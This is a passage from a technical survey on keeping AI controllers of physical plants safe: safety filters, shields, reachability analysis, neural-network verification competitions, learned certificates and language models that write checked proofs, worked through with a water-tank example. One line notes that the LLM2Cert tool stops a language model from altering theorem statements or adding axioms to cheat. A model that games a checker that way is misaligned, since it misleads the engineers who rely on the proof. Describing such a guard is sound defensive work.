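The plan starts from the plant's present state $x_0$, must stay in the safe set $S$, and must end in $S_T$, a region where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter sends the plan's first command, $u_0$, to the plant. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one and then hands over to the known controller. The black-box switching schemes also check whole sequences, but they only accept or reject the AI controller's command, while a predictive filter looks for the acceptable command closest to it.

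With an ideal valve and a perfect gauge, this filter lets the tank fill at full speed up to 3.952 m, because another minute of full inflow raises the level to exactly 4 m and the next command can then close the inlet. The barrier filter starts intervening at 3.6 m. With the delay and gauge error included, the predictive filter starts intervening at a reading of 3.806 m if the pending commands are for full inflow. The switching module would replace the AI controller at the same threshold, whereas the filter would only reduce the inflow.

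Wabersich and Zeilinger designed their filter for models learned from data, which are uncertain. The true state lies somewhere in a tube around the predicted path. The tube widens with each step ahead, so the filter tightens the limits to match. It also avoids states where the model is poor. The filter guarantees that, with at least a chosen probability, all limits hold at all times. They illustrated the filter on a simulated pendulum.

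### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

No filter can safely let the plant leave the recoverable set, so the largest such set gives the AI controller the most freedom. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes it by treating control as a game against the worst possible disturbance. Let $g(x)$ be the distance to the nearest limit, which for the tank is the smaller of $h - 2.25$ and $4 - h$. The best margin $M$ that a controller can guarantee for all future time satisfies

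$$M(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, M\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

A computer starts with $M = g$ on a grid of states and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The states with $M \ge 0$ form the largest recoverable set. The filter passes every command that keeps the plant in this set whatever the disturbance, and replaces any other command with the one that achieves the maximum in the equation. In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

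The size of the grid limits this method. With the valve's delay, the tank has three state variables: the level and the two commands that have not yet taken effect. At 100 values per variable, the grid has a million points, and with six variables it would have a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous variables.

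For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate $M$. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes such a filter for a drive-by-wire test car on a closed course. The approximation can be wrong near the edge of the set, so it has no guarantee until someone verifies the network.

### Shields

A shield comes from a similar game on a simplified model with a finite number of states. For the tank, engineers could divide the levels from 2.25 m to 4 m into 35 cells of 5 cm and allow three inflows: 0, 0.04 and 0.08 m³/s. The calculation then goes as follows:

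1. Mark all 35 cells as safe.
2. For each cell and inflow, list every cell the water could reach in 60 s, for any demand up to the peak.
3. Remove each cell in which every inflow could lead outside the marked cells.
4. Repeat until no more cells drop out. The shield permits, in each remaining cell, the inflows that are certain to lead to another remaining cell.

All 35 cells remain. The shield permits only a closed inlet in the top cell, only the full inflow in the bottom cell, and all three options in every other cell.

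Suppose a fault limits the inflow to 0.04 m³/s, which is less than peak demand. The bottom cell becomes unsafe, because even with the inlet as far open as possible the level could fall from 2.25 m to 2.244 m. The cell above it can lead into the bottom cell, so it becomes unsafe too, and so on until no safe cells are left. No level is safe if peak demand lasts forever, but a full tank would last almost five hours at peak demand, and a real peak may be shorter. A model that includes the time of day would account for this, but it would need many more states.

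Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which use a simplified model, from filters that work on the original continuous model. A shield protects the real tank only if the simplified model includes every way the tank's level can change. Researchers plan a shield for the Danish fjord gates, and its model would have to include every course the sea level might take.

| Method | Model | Computing | Guarantee, if the model is right |
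|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Equations linear in the command, and a valid $b$ | A small optimisation at every step | Limits hold as long as a permitted command exists |
| Predictive filter | A forecasting model with error bounds, and a safe end region | A larger optimisation at every step | Limits hold, with a chosen probability if the model is statistical |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | Full equations and the range of disturbances | Heavy, but done in advance | Limits hold in the worst case, from every recoverable state |
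| Shield | A finite set of states with every possible transition | Heavy, but done in advance, then a table lookup | Limits hold in the worst case, from the states that survive |

### Optimal reinforcement learning under a filter

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that a safety filter need not reduce performance, contrary to what many researchers assume. In their method, a policy trains in an environment where every command passes through a filter, with a reward that doesn't include safety, and then runs with the same filter. As training approaches the optimum, the filtered policy's long-run reward approaches that of the best policy that never issues an unsafe command.

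A perfect filter doesn't change safe commands, so the best safe policy performs as well with the filter as without it. The best result with the filter is therefore at least as good as the benchmark, and it can't be better because only safe commands reach the plant.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The filter must be perfect. It blocks every command that leads out of the largest recoverable set and changes no other.
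- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.

The tank's barrier filter is imperfect because at 3.9 m it cuts a minute of full inflow that would have raised the level only to 3.948 m. The effect is small, adding about five minutes to the time it takes to fill the last 30 cm below 3.9 m. A bigger difficulty is that a real waterworks changes over time, as pumps age and chlorine decays faster in summer. The theorem also does not establish how long training takes.

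Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting walls or pillars. The car had more than 40 observed variables, too many for an exact calculation, so they trained neural networks to approximate the largest safe set and a fallback policy. One filter used the network's estimate of whether each state was safe. Some violations still occurred, but fewer than with either of two standard methods that had no filter. The other filter simulated each proposed command followed by the fallback, and allowed the command only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as standing still. With this filter, there were no violations in either task in five training runs. With either filter, the final rewards matched or exceeded those of the standard methods.

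That perfect record depends on a car being safe once it stops. The tank has no comparable safe state, because the town keeps drawing water after the inlet closes.

### Timid controllers and dependence on the filter

A barrier filter can still trap a system in a cycle or at a resting point that nobody intended, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. For example, a robot may head straight for a goal behind an obstacle. Near the obstacle, the permitted command closest to the controller's may be to stop, and the robot then stays there. The researchers tune the controller and the filter together, which removed these unintended resting points in their simulations. Their method covers linear systems with linear controllers, which leaves out most neural networks.

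*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) measures how timid three designs are by the set of states in which each leaves the controller's commands unchanged. By that measure, the predictive filter for the ideal tank is less timid than the barrier filter, since it stays inactive up to 3.952 m instead of 3.6 m. A less timid filter also leaves less room for errors in the model.

A correction can also take a learned policy into situations it has never seen. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on human demonstrations to sort blocks while a person reached into the same area. A barrier filter steered the arm away from the person, often into positions absent from the training data, and the arm completed the task in 43% of runs. Their own filter only slows or stops the arm along its intended path, which again works because a stopped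 arm is safe. With this filter, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs and broke no safety limits. Without any filter, it succeeded in 77%, but every run broke the limits.

Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, object that filters are short-sighted and may correct each command yet still leave the plant on a poor course overall. In the tank, an AI controller that postpones filling until the last cheap hour runs into the cap, whereas one that accounted for the cap would start earlier. Wu and Drgoňa prefer to train a policy that satisfies the limits without a filter, which requires a proof about the policy itself.

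The usual reply is to train the policy with the filter in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the optimality result to two-player games and tested it with simulated four-legged robots that try to reach each other's end of a small field. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their matches. Adding the same filter to already trained policies raised the share of matches without a safety violation by up to 22 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. Those policies kept proposing unsafe commands, so the filter kept interrupting them. *FAITH* (2026) likewise reports lower task rewards when a policy is trained without its filter.

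But a policy that learns with a filter may come to depend on it. Yang and colleagues trained policies to cross a simulated area with obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter, and a penalty for needing it | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained only with the filter did worse than one trained without it. It had no reason to learn which commands were dangerous, because the filter had always removed them. Adding the penalty largely solved this problem. Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid robot without a filter, partly because noisy measurements make filters hard to use on real robots. A success rate of 92.7% is too low to justify removing the filter at a waterworks, but it does make a filter failure less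 dangerous.

An AI controller's dependence on the filter also affects how reliable the filter has to be. If the controller runs into the cap every night, a fault in the filter could cause an overflow within a day, so the filter needs a limit on its rate of dangerous failures per hour, as a trip that acts often does. Staff should therefore count the filter's interventions, as they count demands on the trip.

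### Tests on physical robots

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou et al., 2026) describes adding a barrier filter to learned policies on two real robots. On an arm, the policy alone exceeded a joint limit and triggered a shutdown, but with the filter the arm stayed within the limit. On a humanoid with 19 joints, the filter reduced violations of joint, motor and collision limits from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Each cycle took about 0.35 ms, less than 15% of the time available.

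In simulation the humanoid had no violations at all with the filter. The difference comes from the model. The manufacturer's description of the robot was wrong by more than 8 kg, over 10% of its weight, and the researchers could correct it only approximately. They derived a bound for such errors. If the model's error changes $\dot b$ by at most $\delta$, then

$$b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t} - \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right)$$

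so the robot can exceed a limit by at most $\delta/\alpha$. (This version is for limits on speed. Position limits have a similar one.)

The formula applies only if the filter can always command enough correction. Suppose the tank's inlet leaks 0.002 m³/s when closed. Then $\delta$ is 0.00002 m/s, and the formula gives an excess of 1 cm, but to hold the level there the filter would have to pull water back out through the inlet. It cannot, so the level keeps rising while nobody draws water, and only another valve or an overflow pipe can stop it.

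A filter's protection depends on which limits it includes. In another simulated test, Muraccioli and colleagues ordered the humanoid to walk faster than it could manage. Without the filter, it broke a joint or collision limit after a median of 2.6 s. With the filter, it broke none, but staying upright was not among the limits, and every run still ended in a fall after about 3 s. A waterworks filter that contained only equipment limits would likewise leave the town unprotected.

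Wu and colleagues tested their four-legged robot against a human opponent in ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. The robot achieved its aim in seven trials in each role. It violated the safety limits in three of the 20 trials, two as attacker and one as defender. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, but the robot used a learned approximation.

Two studies use small systems that are more like a waterworks. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned filter with a predictive one on systems that include four simulated tanks. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) models three connected tanks, each with a floor area of 150 cm² and a permitted level of 12 to 30 cm. Its controller adjusts the valves every half second. The storage tank's inflow changes only once a minute, and each change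 takes effect two minutes later.

### When no permitted command exists

A filter's optimisation problem may have no solution. Suppose the storage tank is at 3 m when the chlorine concentration falls to 0.5 mg/L, which raises the minimum level at peak demand to 3.6 m. For a minimum level $L$ and peak demand, the barrier condition is

$$u \ge 0.05 - 0.2\,(h - L)$$

At 3 m this requires 0.17 m³/s, more than twice what the inlet can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test in advance for such conflicts between safety limits and what actuators can deliver. For linear systems, its certificates identify regions in which the filter always has a solution.

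Some conflicts come only from the filter's settings. The overflow limit requires $u \le 0.2\,(4-h)$, and both conditions can hold only if the minimum level $L$ is at most 3.75 m. At 0.47 mg/L of chlorine, $L$ is about 3.83 m, so no inflow satisfies both conditions at any water level, even though 17 cm of safe levels remain. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.002 to 0.004 removes this conflict by making the conditions compatible for $L$ up to 3.875 m.

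In other cases, no available command satisfies every constraint. Suppose the waterworks limits chlorine to 1 mg/L because of by-products. It does not filter its river water, which is at 10 °C and pH 7, so the law requires a CT of about 110 mg·min/L. At peak demand, a full tank at 1 mg/L reaches only 66.7 mg·min/L. The works would need about 1.65 mg/L of chlorine or a demand of at most 0.03 m³/s, but it does not control demand. In the network simulated by Monsia and colleagues, the water entered with chlorine already at or above the permitted maximum and controllers could only add more, so a safety filter that enforced the maximum near the entrance would often have had no solution.

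The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, along with up-to-date measurements and corrective actions that the plant can carry out. Muraccioli and colleagues tested two fallbacks on a simulated humanoid walking over uneven ground. One damped the joints, and the other passed on the learned policy's command with only the motor limits enforced. The robot stayed up for about as long with either fallback, but neither keeps the filter's safety guarantee.

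A more systematic fallback is to relax the limits by as little as possible. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it allows violations but penalises them. In their model, this method steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. It suits a disturbance that pushes the level slightly over its limit, but it does not determine which of two conflicting limits to relax.

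For that, engineers have to rank the limits. In the control system that fills the JUNO neutrino detector with liquid, described in *Design and Verification of the JUNO Liquid Filling Control System* (2025), pressure and liquid level take precedence over less important quantities. The waterworks can build such a ranking into its filter by keeping the minimum CT as a hard limit and allowing chlorine to exceed its maximum by an amount $s$:

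$$\min_{u,\ s \ge 0}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 + \rho\, s \quad \text{subject to} \quad CT \ge 110, \quad C \le 1 + s$$

Here $u$ includes the chlorine dose. If $\rho$ is large enough, $s$ is zero whenever both limits can be met, and otherwise as small as the minimum CT allows. Giving the minimum CT priority over the chlorine limit agrees with the public-health exception in the US rule on maximum chlorine. With the priority reversed, the filter would respond to a conflict between the limits by keeping chlorine at 1 mg/L and sending out under-treated water, and it would report no error.

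## Proving properties of the neural controller

Backup controllers and safety filters protect a plant without any proof about the AI controller. A proof about the controller itself would help where no good backup exists, or where a filter would interrupt the controller all day. Such a proof is possible in principle, because a trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function. Researchers work on three kinds:

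| What the proof covers | Example for the storage tank | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | Above 3.9 m, the network never commands more than 0.01 m³/s | One decision |
| The network and the plant together | From any level between 3.5 m and 4 m, the tank does not overflow in the next hour | A fixed number of steps |
| A certificate, which is a function of the plant's state | The margin below the overflow can never become negative | Unlimited |

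### A one-neuron controller for the tank

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. A common one is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a network with a single ReLU neuron sets the tank's inflow from its level:

$$u = \max(0,\ 0.32 - 0.08h)$$

The commanded inflow falls from 0.08 m³/s at 3 m to zero at 4 m. With an ideal valve and no demand, the level after 60 s is $h + 0.6u$, where $h$ is the starting level in metres and $u$ is the commanded inflow in m³/s. The task is to prove that no starting level from 3.5 m to 4 m leads to an overflow.

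The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Here the inflow lies between 0 and 0.04 m³/s, which gives an upper bound of 4 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 4.024 m on the next level. This is a false alarm, because the calculation pairs the highest level with the largest inflow, which the network commands only at the lowest level.

A better method keeps the relation between level and inflow. The neuron's sum is never negative in this range, so the ReLU changes nothing and

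$$h_{k+1} = h_k + 0.6\,(0.32 - 0.08\,h_k) = 0.952\,h_k + 0.192$$

The next level therefore lies between 3.524 m and exactly 4 m, and the tank does not overflow.

The interval method would still fail if the range were cut into smaller pieces. For the top piece, of width $w$, its upper bound on the next level is $4 + 0.048w$, which approaches 4 m as $w$ shrinks but always stays above it.

### Constraint solving and ACAS Xu

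Another way to prove a property is to search for a counterexample and find that none exists. The verifier writes down the network, the plant and the opposite of the desired property as constraints, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them all. For example, it could look for a level anywhere in the safe set, from 2.25 m to 4 m, that leads to an overflow. Below 3 m the network asks for more than 0.08 m³/s, which is all the inlet can deliver, so there are two cases:

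- From 3 m upwards, an overflow requires $0.952h + 0.192 > 4$, and therefore $h > 4$.
- Below 3 m, it requires $h + 0.048 > 4$, and therefore $h > 3.952$.

Both cases contradict their own assumptions, so there is no counterexample.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one.

The 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, have 300 neurons each. Each network uses five numbers about the encounter to score five possible turn advisories. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver they applied to these networks. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) describes Reluplex as an extension of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. Reluplex creates separate variables for a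 neuron's active and inactive states and explores the assignments that satisfy the constraints. Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. The same networks are still used as a benchmark, with 186 combinations of network and property and, in 2026, a time limit of 116 s for each.

### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Most of the best current verifiers start with an approximation that avoids the separate cases. If a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $-a$ and $b$, with both $a$ and $b$ positive, two straight lines enclose its ReLU:

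$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{b\,(z+a)}{a+b}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. This method, called linear bound propagation, runs fast on graphics processors.

The tank can show why the choice of $\alpha$ matters. With the inlet's limit included, the inflow for levels up to 4 m is $0.08 - \max(0,\ 0.08h - 0.24)$. Over the whole safe set, the sum $0.08h - 0.24$ runs from −0.06 to 0.08, so the neuron can be active or inactive. The lower line gives

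$$h_{k+1} \le h_k + 0.048 - 0.6\,\alpha\,(0.08\,h_k - 0.24)$$

which is largest at 4 m, where it equals $4.048 - 0.048\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ the verifier raises a false alarm, and with $\alpha = 1$ it proves the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically for every neuron.

In a larger network, the best slopes may still leave a false alarm. The verifier then splits the problem into two branches, either by dividing the input region or by treating one neuron as active in one branch and inactive in the other. In the tank example, the active branch is exactly the line $0.952h + 0.192$, and the inactive branch reaches at most 3.048 m. The verifier calculates new bounds for each branch, drops the branches whose bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. The number of branches can still grow exponentially, but good bounds eliminate most of them early.

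### Verification competition results

The annual VNN-COMP compares verifiers on networks and properties that researchers submit in a standard format. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the following year there were 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 instances, each with one network, one property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results, among others:

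| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The winner decided 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came second, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries to find a counterexample and then calculates linear bounds without branching. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner but only about a quarter as many proofs. Part of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

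The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The largest was an image classifier, and the checks on it concerned small changes to a given image. A controller needs a proof for every state in which the plant may operate, usually a much larger region. Even checks on single images can be too hard. With a limit of 1,000 s, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks when Kaulen tested it on six image classifiers.

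One benchmark from industrial control uses networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters to predict good operating points for a power grid. The verifier must prove that, for all loads near a given one, the prediction violates the limits on power lines, generators and voltages by no more than a set tolerance. But the researchers who proposed the benchmark note that these changes in load do not exactly match physical laws.

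### Network and plant over time

A proof about one decision does not show where a sequence of decisions leads. Closed-loop reachability calculates that by following a whole set of states through time:

1. Start with all the states in which the plant might be.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give in those states.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state that the plant could reach before the next command.
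4. Repeat from the new enclosure, and check each one against the limits.

Each enclosure includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and the next step treats them as reachable. In the tank, plain intervals raise the upper end of the computed range by 2.4 cm at every step and never raise the lower end. After an hour, they give a range from 3.5 m to 5.44 m, while the true levels lie between 3.974 m and 4 m.

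Better tools describe the set with shapes that preserve the relations between variables, or split the starting set into small pieces. Verisig, an early tool from 2019, converted the network into the same kind of equations as the plant's, so that an existing reachability tool could handle both.

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of such tools. In 2026 four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, all with fewer than 1,000 neurons in the controller, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. Some of the results were:

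| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers of the network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 neurons | 6 s | Proved by two tools for both controllers |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 neurons | 3 s | Proved by three tools within 8 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 of 64 neurons | 5 s | Proved in 33 s by CORA and 58 minutes by CROWN-Reach |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 of 256 neurons | 40 s | No proof for the full starting set |

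At least one tool settled 21 of the 23 benchmark instances, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. The other two were the docking spacecraft and a pole balanced on a cart. The spacecraft looked stable in simulation, but CORA's enclosure grew until it was useless. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 s, so a 10 s test has 500 decisions, and each one can add to the error. CORA completed the cart proof only after the starting range of every variable was reduced to 40% of its original width.

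The number of state variables alone therefore does not determine how hard a proof is. How the controller was trained also matters. CORA verified two controllers with the same structure for the robot in the first row, taking 412 s for the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but only 2.3 s for the one trained on sets of states instead of single points. The tools could settle essentially the same instances as in 2025, although some tools became faster.

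One benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance tests the flight that results from the networks' output, which the original ACAS Xu properties did not cover. Nine small networks produce the pilot's instructions for climbing or descending, and verification tools follow the flight for ten seconds. In five of the eight cases, the aircraft came within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, which the specification forbids.

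These proofs cover only seconds, but the tank must never overflow. A finite calculation can still cover all time if the enclosure ends up inside the set where it started. This happens in the tank after one step, when the enclosure runs from 3.524 m to 4 m and so lies inside the starting range of 3.5 m to 4 m. The starting range is therefore an invariant set, at least while nobody draws water.

### Learned certificates

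A certificate proves such a result without following the plant through time. For the tank, take the margin $B = 4 - h$, the same barrier function that a safety filter could use. With no demand and a level between 3 m and 4 m, the network's next step gives

$$B_{k+1} = 4 - (0.952\,h_k + 0.192) = 0.952\,B_k$$

A margin that starts positive therefore stays positive. Below 3 m, the margin is more than 1 m and shrinks by only 4.8 cm a step. Demand can only increase the margin. The level also stays above the lower limit, because below 3 m the network opens the inlet fully and the level rises even at peak demand. The network therefore keeps the tank in its safe set for all time.

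Without demand, $B$ decreases steadily towards zero in this range, so it is also a Lyapunov function for the tank, and the level approaches 4 m. If the level were 3.5 m at the start of a quiet night, the controller would set off the trip at 3.9 m after about 33 minutes. The proof that the tank cannot overflow is correct, but a waterworks would also want to prove that the controller does not cause trips.

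For most plants, a certificate is harder to guess, so researchers train a second neural network to be the certificate and use a verifier to check it. A bad certificate does no harm if the verifier rejects it. When the verifier finds a state where the conditions fail, the researchers add that state to the training data and try again.

In Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, the University of Waterloo's Jun Liu and co-workers trained networks to satisfy an equation due to Zubov. For a plant with $\dot x = f(x)$ and its target at zero, one standard form is

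$$\nabla W(x)^\top f(x) = -\omega(x)\,\big(1 - W(x)\big), \qquad W(0) = 0$$

where $\omega$ is positive everywhere except at the target. The solution $W$ is below 1 exactly in the states from which the plant returns to its target. An approximate solution can therefore certify nearly all of that region, while an ellipsoid often covers only part of it.

Training leaves small errors, so the researchers checked the Lyapunov conditions with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. On several nonlinear examples, their certificates outperformed those from sum-of-squares programming, a traditional method that uses polynomials. The team is turning the method into an open-source toolbox and looking for industrial partners, according to the University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?*.

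VNN-COMP now includes benchmarks for certificates too. One set has networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for plants with two to six state variables, and requires a proof over the entire bounded state space. Another concerns the stability of a drone, but it replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network. A proof applies to that network, so someone still has to show that the network models the drone's motion accurately.

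### Checking certificates during operation

Some learned certificates are too hard to verify in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) tested barrier functions for a satellite approaching another, a system with six state variables. An existing verifier took 50 s for a barrier network with two hidden layers of 8 neurons and 253 s for a network with four such layers. It had not finished after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

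The researchers instead checked the certificate only where the satellite was about to go. At 100 grid points per variable, a single course needs only about a hundred points, instead of a trillion for the whole state space. Their monitor does not need to know how the controller works, only the limits on its commands. It repeats these steps while the satellite flies:

1. Enclose every state that the satellite could reach within a chosen time.
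2. If the enclosure does not touch the unsafe region, carry on.
3. Otherwise, find the certificate's boundary between the present state and the unsafe region. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so check the barrier conditions in each piece along the boundary that the satellite could reach.
4. If a piece fails, issue a warning and start a fail-safe response.

The average check took less than 16 ms, while the satellite received a new command every 100 ms. In 323 simulated runs with the eight-layer network, the monitor found faults in the certificate in 5 runs when it checked 4 s ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 s ahead. The certificate, which the verifier had been unable to verify, was therefore wrong, but mostly in places the satellite would not reach within a few seconds.

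Such a monitor lacks the main advantage of a certificate, which is knowing before the plant starts that it will stay safe. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a warning near the edge of the certified region may come too late for the fail-safe response. Checks also take longer there, because more pieces of the network are within reach. A waterworks that relied on the method would therefore still need a backup controller.

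### Language models that write proofs

In 2026, researchers began using language models to find proofs about control systems. A separate program checks every proof, so a mistake by the language model wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous physics. The language model analyses the problem, then proposes a proof script. If the prover rejects the script, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again.

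The five test problems included keeping a chemical reaction at a safe temperature and running the coolant system of a nuclear plant. The prover's own automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when given the full record of its failed attempts, and all five when given summaries instead. The limit for each problem was eight runs and $24 of computing. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant proof.

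These proofs hold for unlimited time and, unlike a numerical calculation, for all values of parameters such as a train's weight. They are about control rules written as formulas, and none of the five systems had a neural controller. But for four of the problems, the software also worked out a set of permitted commands and proved it safe. Engineers could enforce such a set on a neural controller with a runtime monitor or a shield.

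*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the certificate and, where necessary, the controller. SMT solvers check the certificate's conditions, and the proof assistant Lean handles those that the solvers cannot settle. The method verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the language model had only one attempt and no feedback. The solvers alone could not have verified 22 of the 81.

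In one of these problems, none of the four solvers could prove the last condition, that the barrier function must increase at its edge. The system had two unbounded variables and a cosine in its equations. Two of the solvers do not support cosines, a third needs bounded variables, and the fourth ran out of time after 30 s. The language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, showing that the barrier function increases at a rate of at least 0.3. To prevent cheating, the software lets the language model write the proof but not change the statement, and it rejects proofs with placeholders or additional axioms.

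Such proofs are easier to write when the general theory is already in Lean. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) starts a library that includes Lyapunov's theory of stability and the small-gain theorem, a test for whether two stable systems remain stable when each feeds the other.

### What a proof leaves out

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in what they assume. First, many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and the result can depend on the order in which they add. The bound proved for the tank is exactly 4 m, which leaves no room for rounding error. Engineers can leave room by proving a stricter limit, such as 3.99 m, but they would first have to change this controller because it fills the tank to 4 m.

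Rounding also makes it hard to agree on what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers don't mark another tool's proof as wrong because of it.

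Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times, and Agate, an early prototype with a late bug, 955 times. The organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check, as Lean already checks mathematical proofs.

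The proof may also cover a slightly different controller from the one engineers install. At ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a pendulum's controller meets its specification when it updates its command every 0.05 s. The fourth tool modelled the command as changing continuously, and found that the same network fails. A waterworks that verified a network for 60 s steps would need a new proof before changing the interval.

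Every closed-loop proof also assumes that the plant follows its equations. Fulton and Platzer describe a way to check this during operation. KeYmaera X can derive a monitor from a proved model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. The monitor compares each observed change with what the equations allow. For the tank, it would compare the level with the flows, as in the check for a stuck gauge, and could also detect a leak.

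The hardest requirements to prove are those that nobody can write as a formula. Suppose a waterworks uses a camera and a neural network to judge whether particles in the water have clumped together well enough to settle. No formula over pixel values defines "well enough". Researchers usually prove a substitute property, such as that tiny changes to an image do not change the network's answer. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests this property on two image classifiers that are correct on only about 60% of ordinary test images. A network can therefore be provably stable around many images and still often be wrong.

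Some benchmarks generate the camera images from quantities that engineers can specify. One joins a controller for a taxiing aircraft to a second network that generates the camera's view of the runway from the aircraft's position and heading. The verifier can then work with position and heading instead of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, which may not include those from a dirty camera.

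Language models pose this difficulty and are also enormous, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends against making them the trusted core of a control system. It suggests that engineers apply formal proof to smaller parts with clear requirements, such as the interface that carries a language model's proposals, and check those proposals independently.

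## Checking a language model's proposed setpoints on a simulated plant

Engineers can check a language model's proposals one at a time, even if they can prove very little about the model itself. One way is to simulate each proposal on a copy of the plant and pass it on only if the copy stays within its limits. Rosenthal tested such a check on a simulated distillation column in July 2026. The check made the worst failures much smaller, but it relies on a forecast that can be wrong.

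### Why language models choose setpoints

A supervisory layer sets new targets every 5 to 15 minutes, which leaves time for a language model to respond. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports an average of 34 s per decision and a maximum of 73 s on a laboratory rig with two small heaters. These delays are too long for a regulatory loop that has to act within seconds.

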